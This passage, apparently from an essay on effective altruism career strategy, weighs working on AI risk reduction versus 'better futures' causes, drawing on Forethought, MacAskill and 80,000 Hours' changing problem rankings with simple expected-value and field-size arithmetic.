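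If the student puts a 30% chance on having one year and a 70% chance on having nine, training gives 0.7 × 14 = 9.8 on average, and starting work immediately gives 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 9 = 6.6. Starting immediately is better only if a year of work in the short case matters at least about 12 times as much as a year in the long one. That might be true for someone who is already useful, but it seems unlikely for a beginner.

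MacAskill and Taylor name other efforts whose benefits mostly come late, such as reaching high-school students, supporting candidates for junior political offices, and building up AI safety research in China. They warn that delaying such work can still have drawbacks. A commenter on Ord's *Broad Timelines*, another Forethought essay, expected work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AI comes late, but thought work aimed at late arrival was less likely to remain useful if AI comes early. That is a good reason to favor preparing for early arrival when the choice is close. The commenter also doubted that quality deserves a large share of the effort.

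A more basic problem for people drawn to quality is that there are few jobs. Forethought says the most useful work at present is doing research to find promising approaches and founding organisations to pursue them. It suggests that many other people build up skills or savings and move into the field later. It thinks better-futures work suits generalists who are comfortable in a field without settled methods, and that personal fit will often decide which area someone should choose. For someone who is excellent at computer security and mediocre at philosophy, fit should matter more than most of the arithmetic above.

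### How priorities have shifted

The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, but at first it wrote mainly about misaligned AI seeking power. In April 2025 it decided to focus on helping the transition to AGI go well. Two months later it merged its separate categories into a single ranking and covered more of the problems AI might cause, as *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) explains.

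By spring 2026, 80,000 Hours ranked loss of control first on its list of leading problems, followed by extreme concentration of power and engineered pandemics. Below these it listed "emerging priorities", including the moral status of digital minds, space governance, and people gradually losing influence to AI. Most of these concern the quality of the future at least as much as survival. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide work on reducing any kind of risk from AI, and that only a handful work on AI-enabled power grabs.

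80,000 Hours still includes global health, factory farming and climate change in its ranking, but it no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to advanced AI, so the positions of these three reflect older research. It also says that someone who rejected its views about AI, future generations and animals might put global health first.

In 2025 MacAskill proposed that about 15% of people in the effective altruism movement, rising to 30% or more, work mainly on causes outside its usual ones, such as AI-enabled coups and the rights of digital beings. He thought an extra person in these areas would generally do more good than an extra person in technical AI safety, which already had training programmes and very high salaries. He admitted that there weren't yet enough organisations to employ all these people, and expected most of them to do something else until there were. He compared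 the situation to work on AI takeover around 2014.

One critic thought MacAskill put too much weight on new ideas and too little on the people already getting things done, and warned against moving them to the next cause just as they became effective. MacAskill replied that a movement with the wrong priorities loses much of the good it could do, however well it carries them out. A reader of Forethought's newsletter complained that talk of flourishing leaves out the catastrophes happening now. MacAskill acknowledged that his case for new causes might look very weak to anyone who thinks an AI takeover is highly likely.

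A modest shift is easier to defend than a large one. Suppose 50 people leave a field of 1,000 working on alignment and control and join a field of 50 working on AI-enabled coups. The first field shrinks by 5% and the second doubles. If progress depends on the logarithm of a field's size, the move is worthwhile unless a given percentage growth in the first field is more than about 13 times as valuable as the same percentage growth in the second. If another 450 people followed, the first field would have lost half its original workforce, and the later arrivals would on average have added much less to the second field than the first 50 did.
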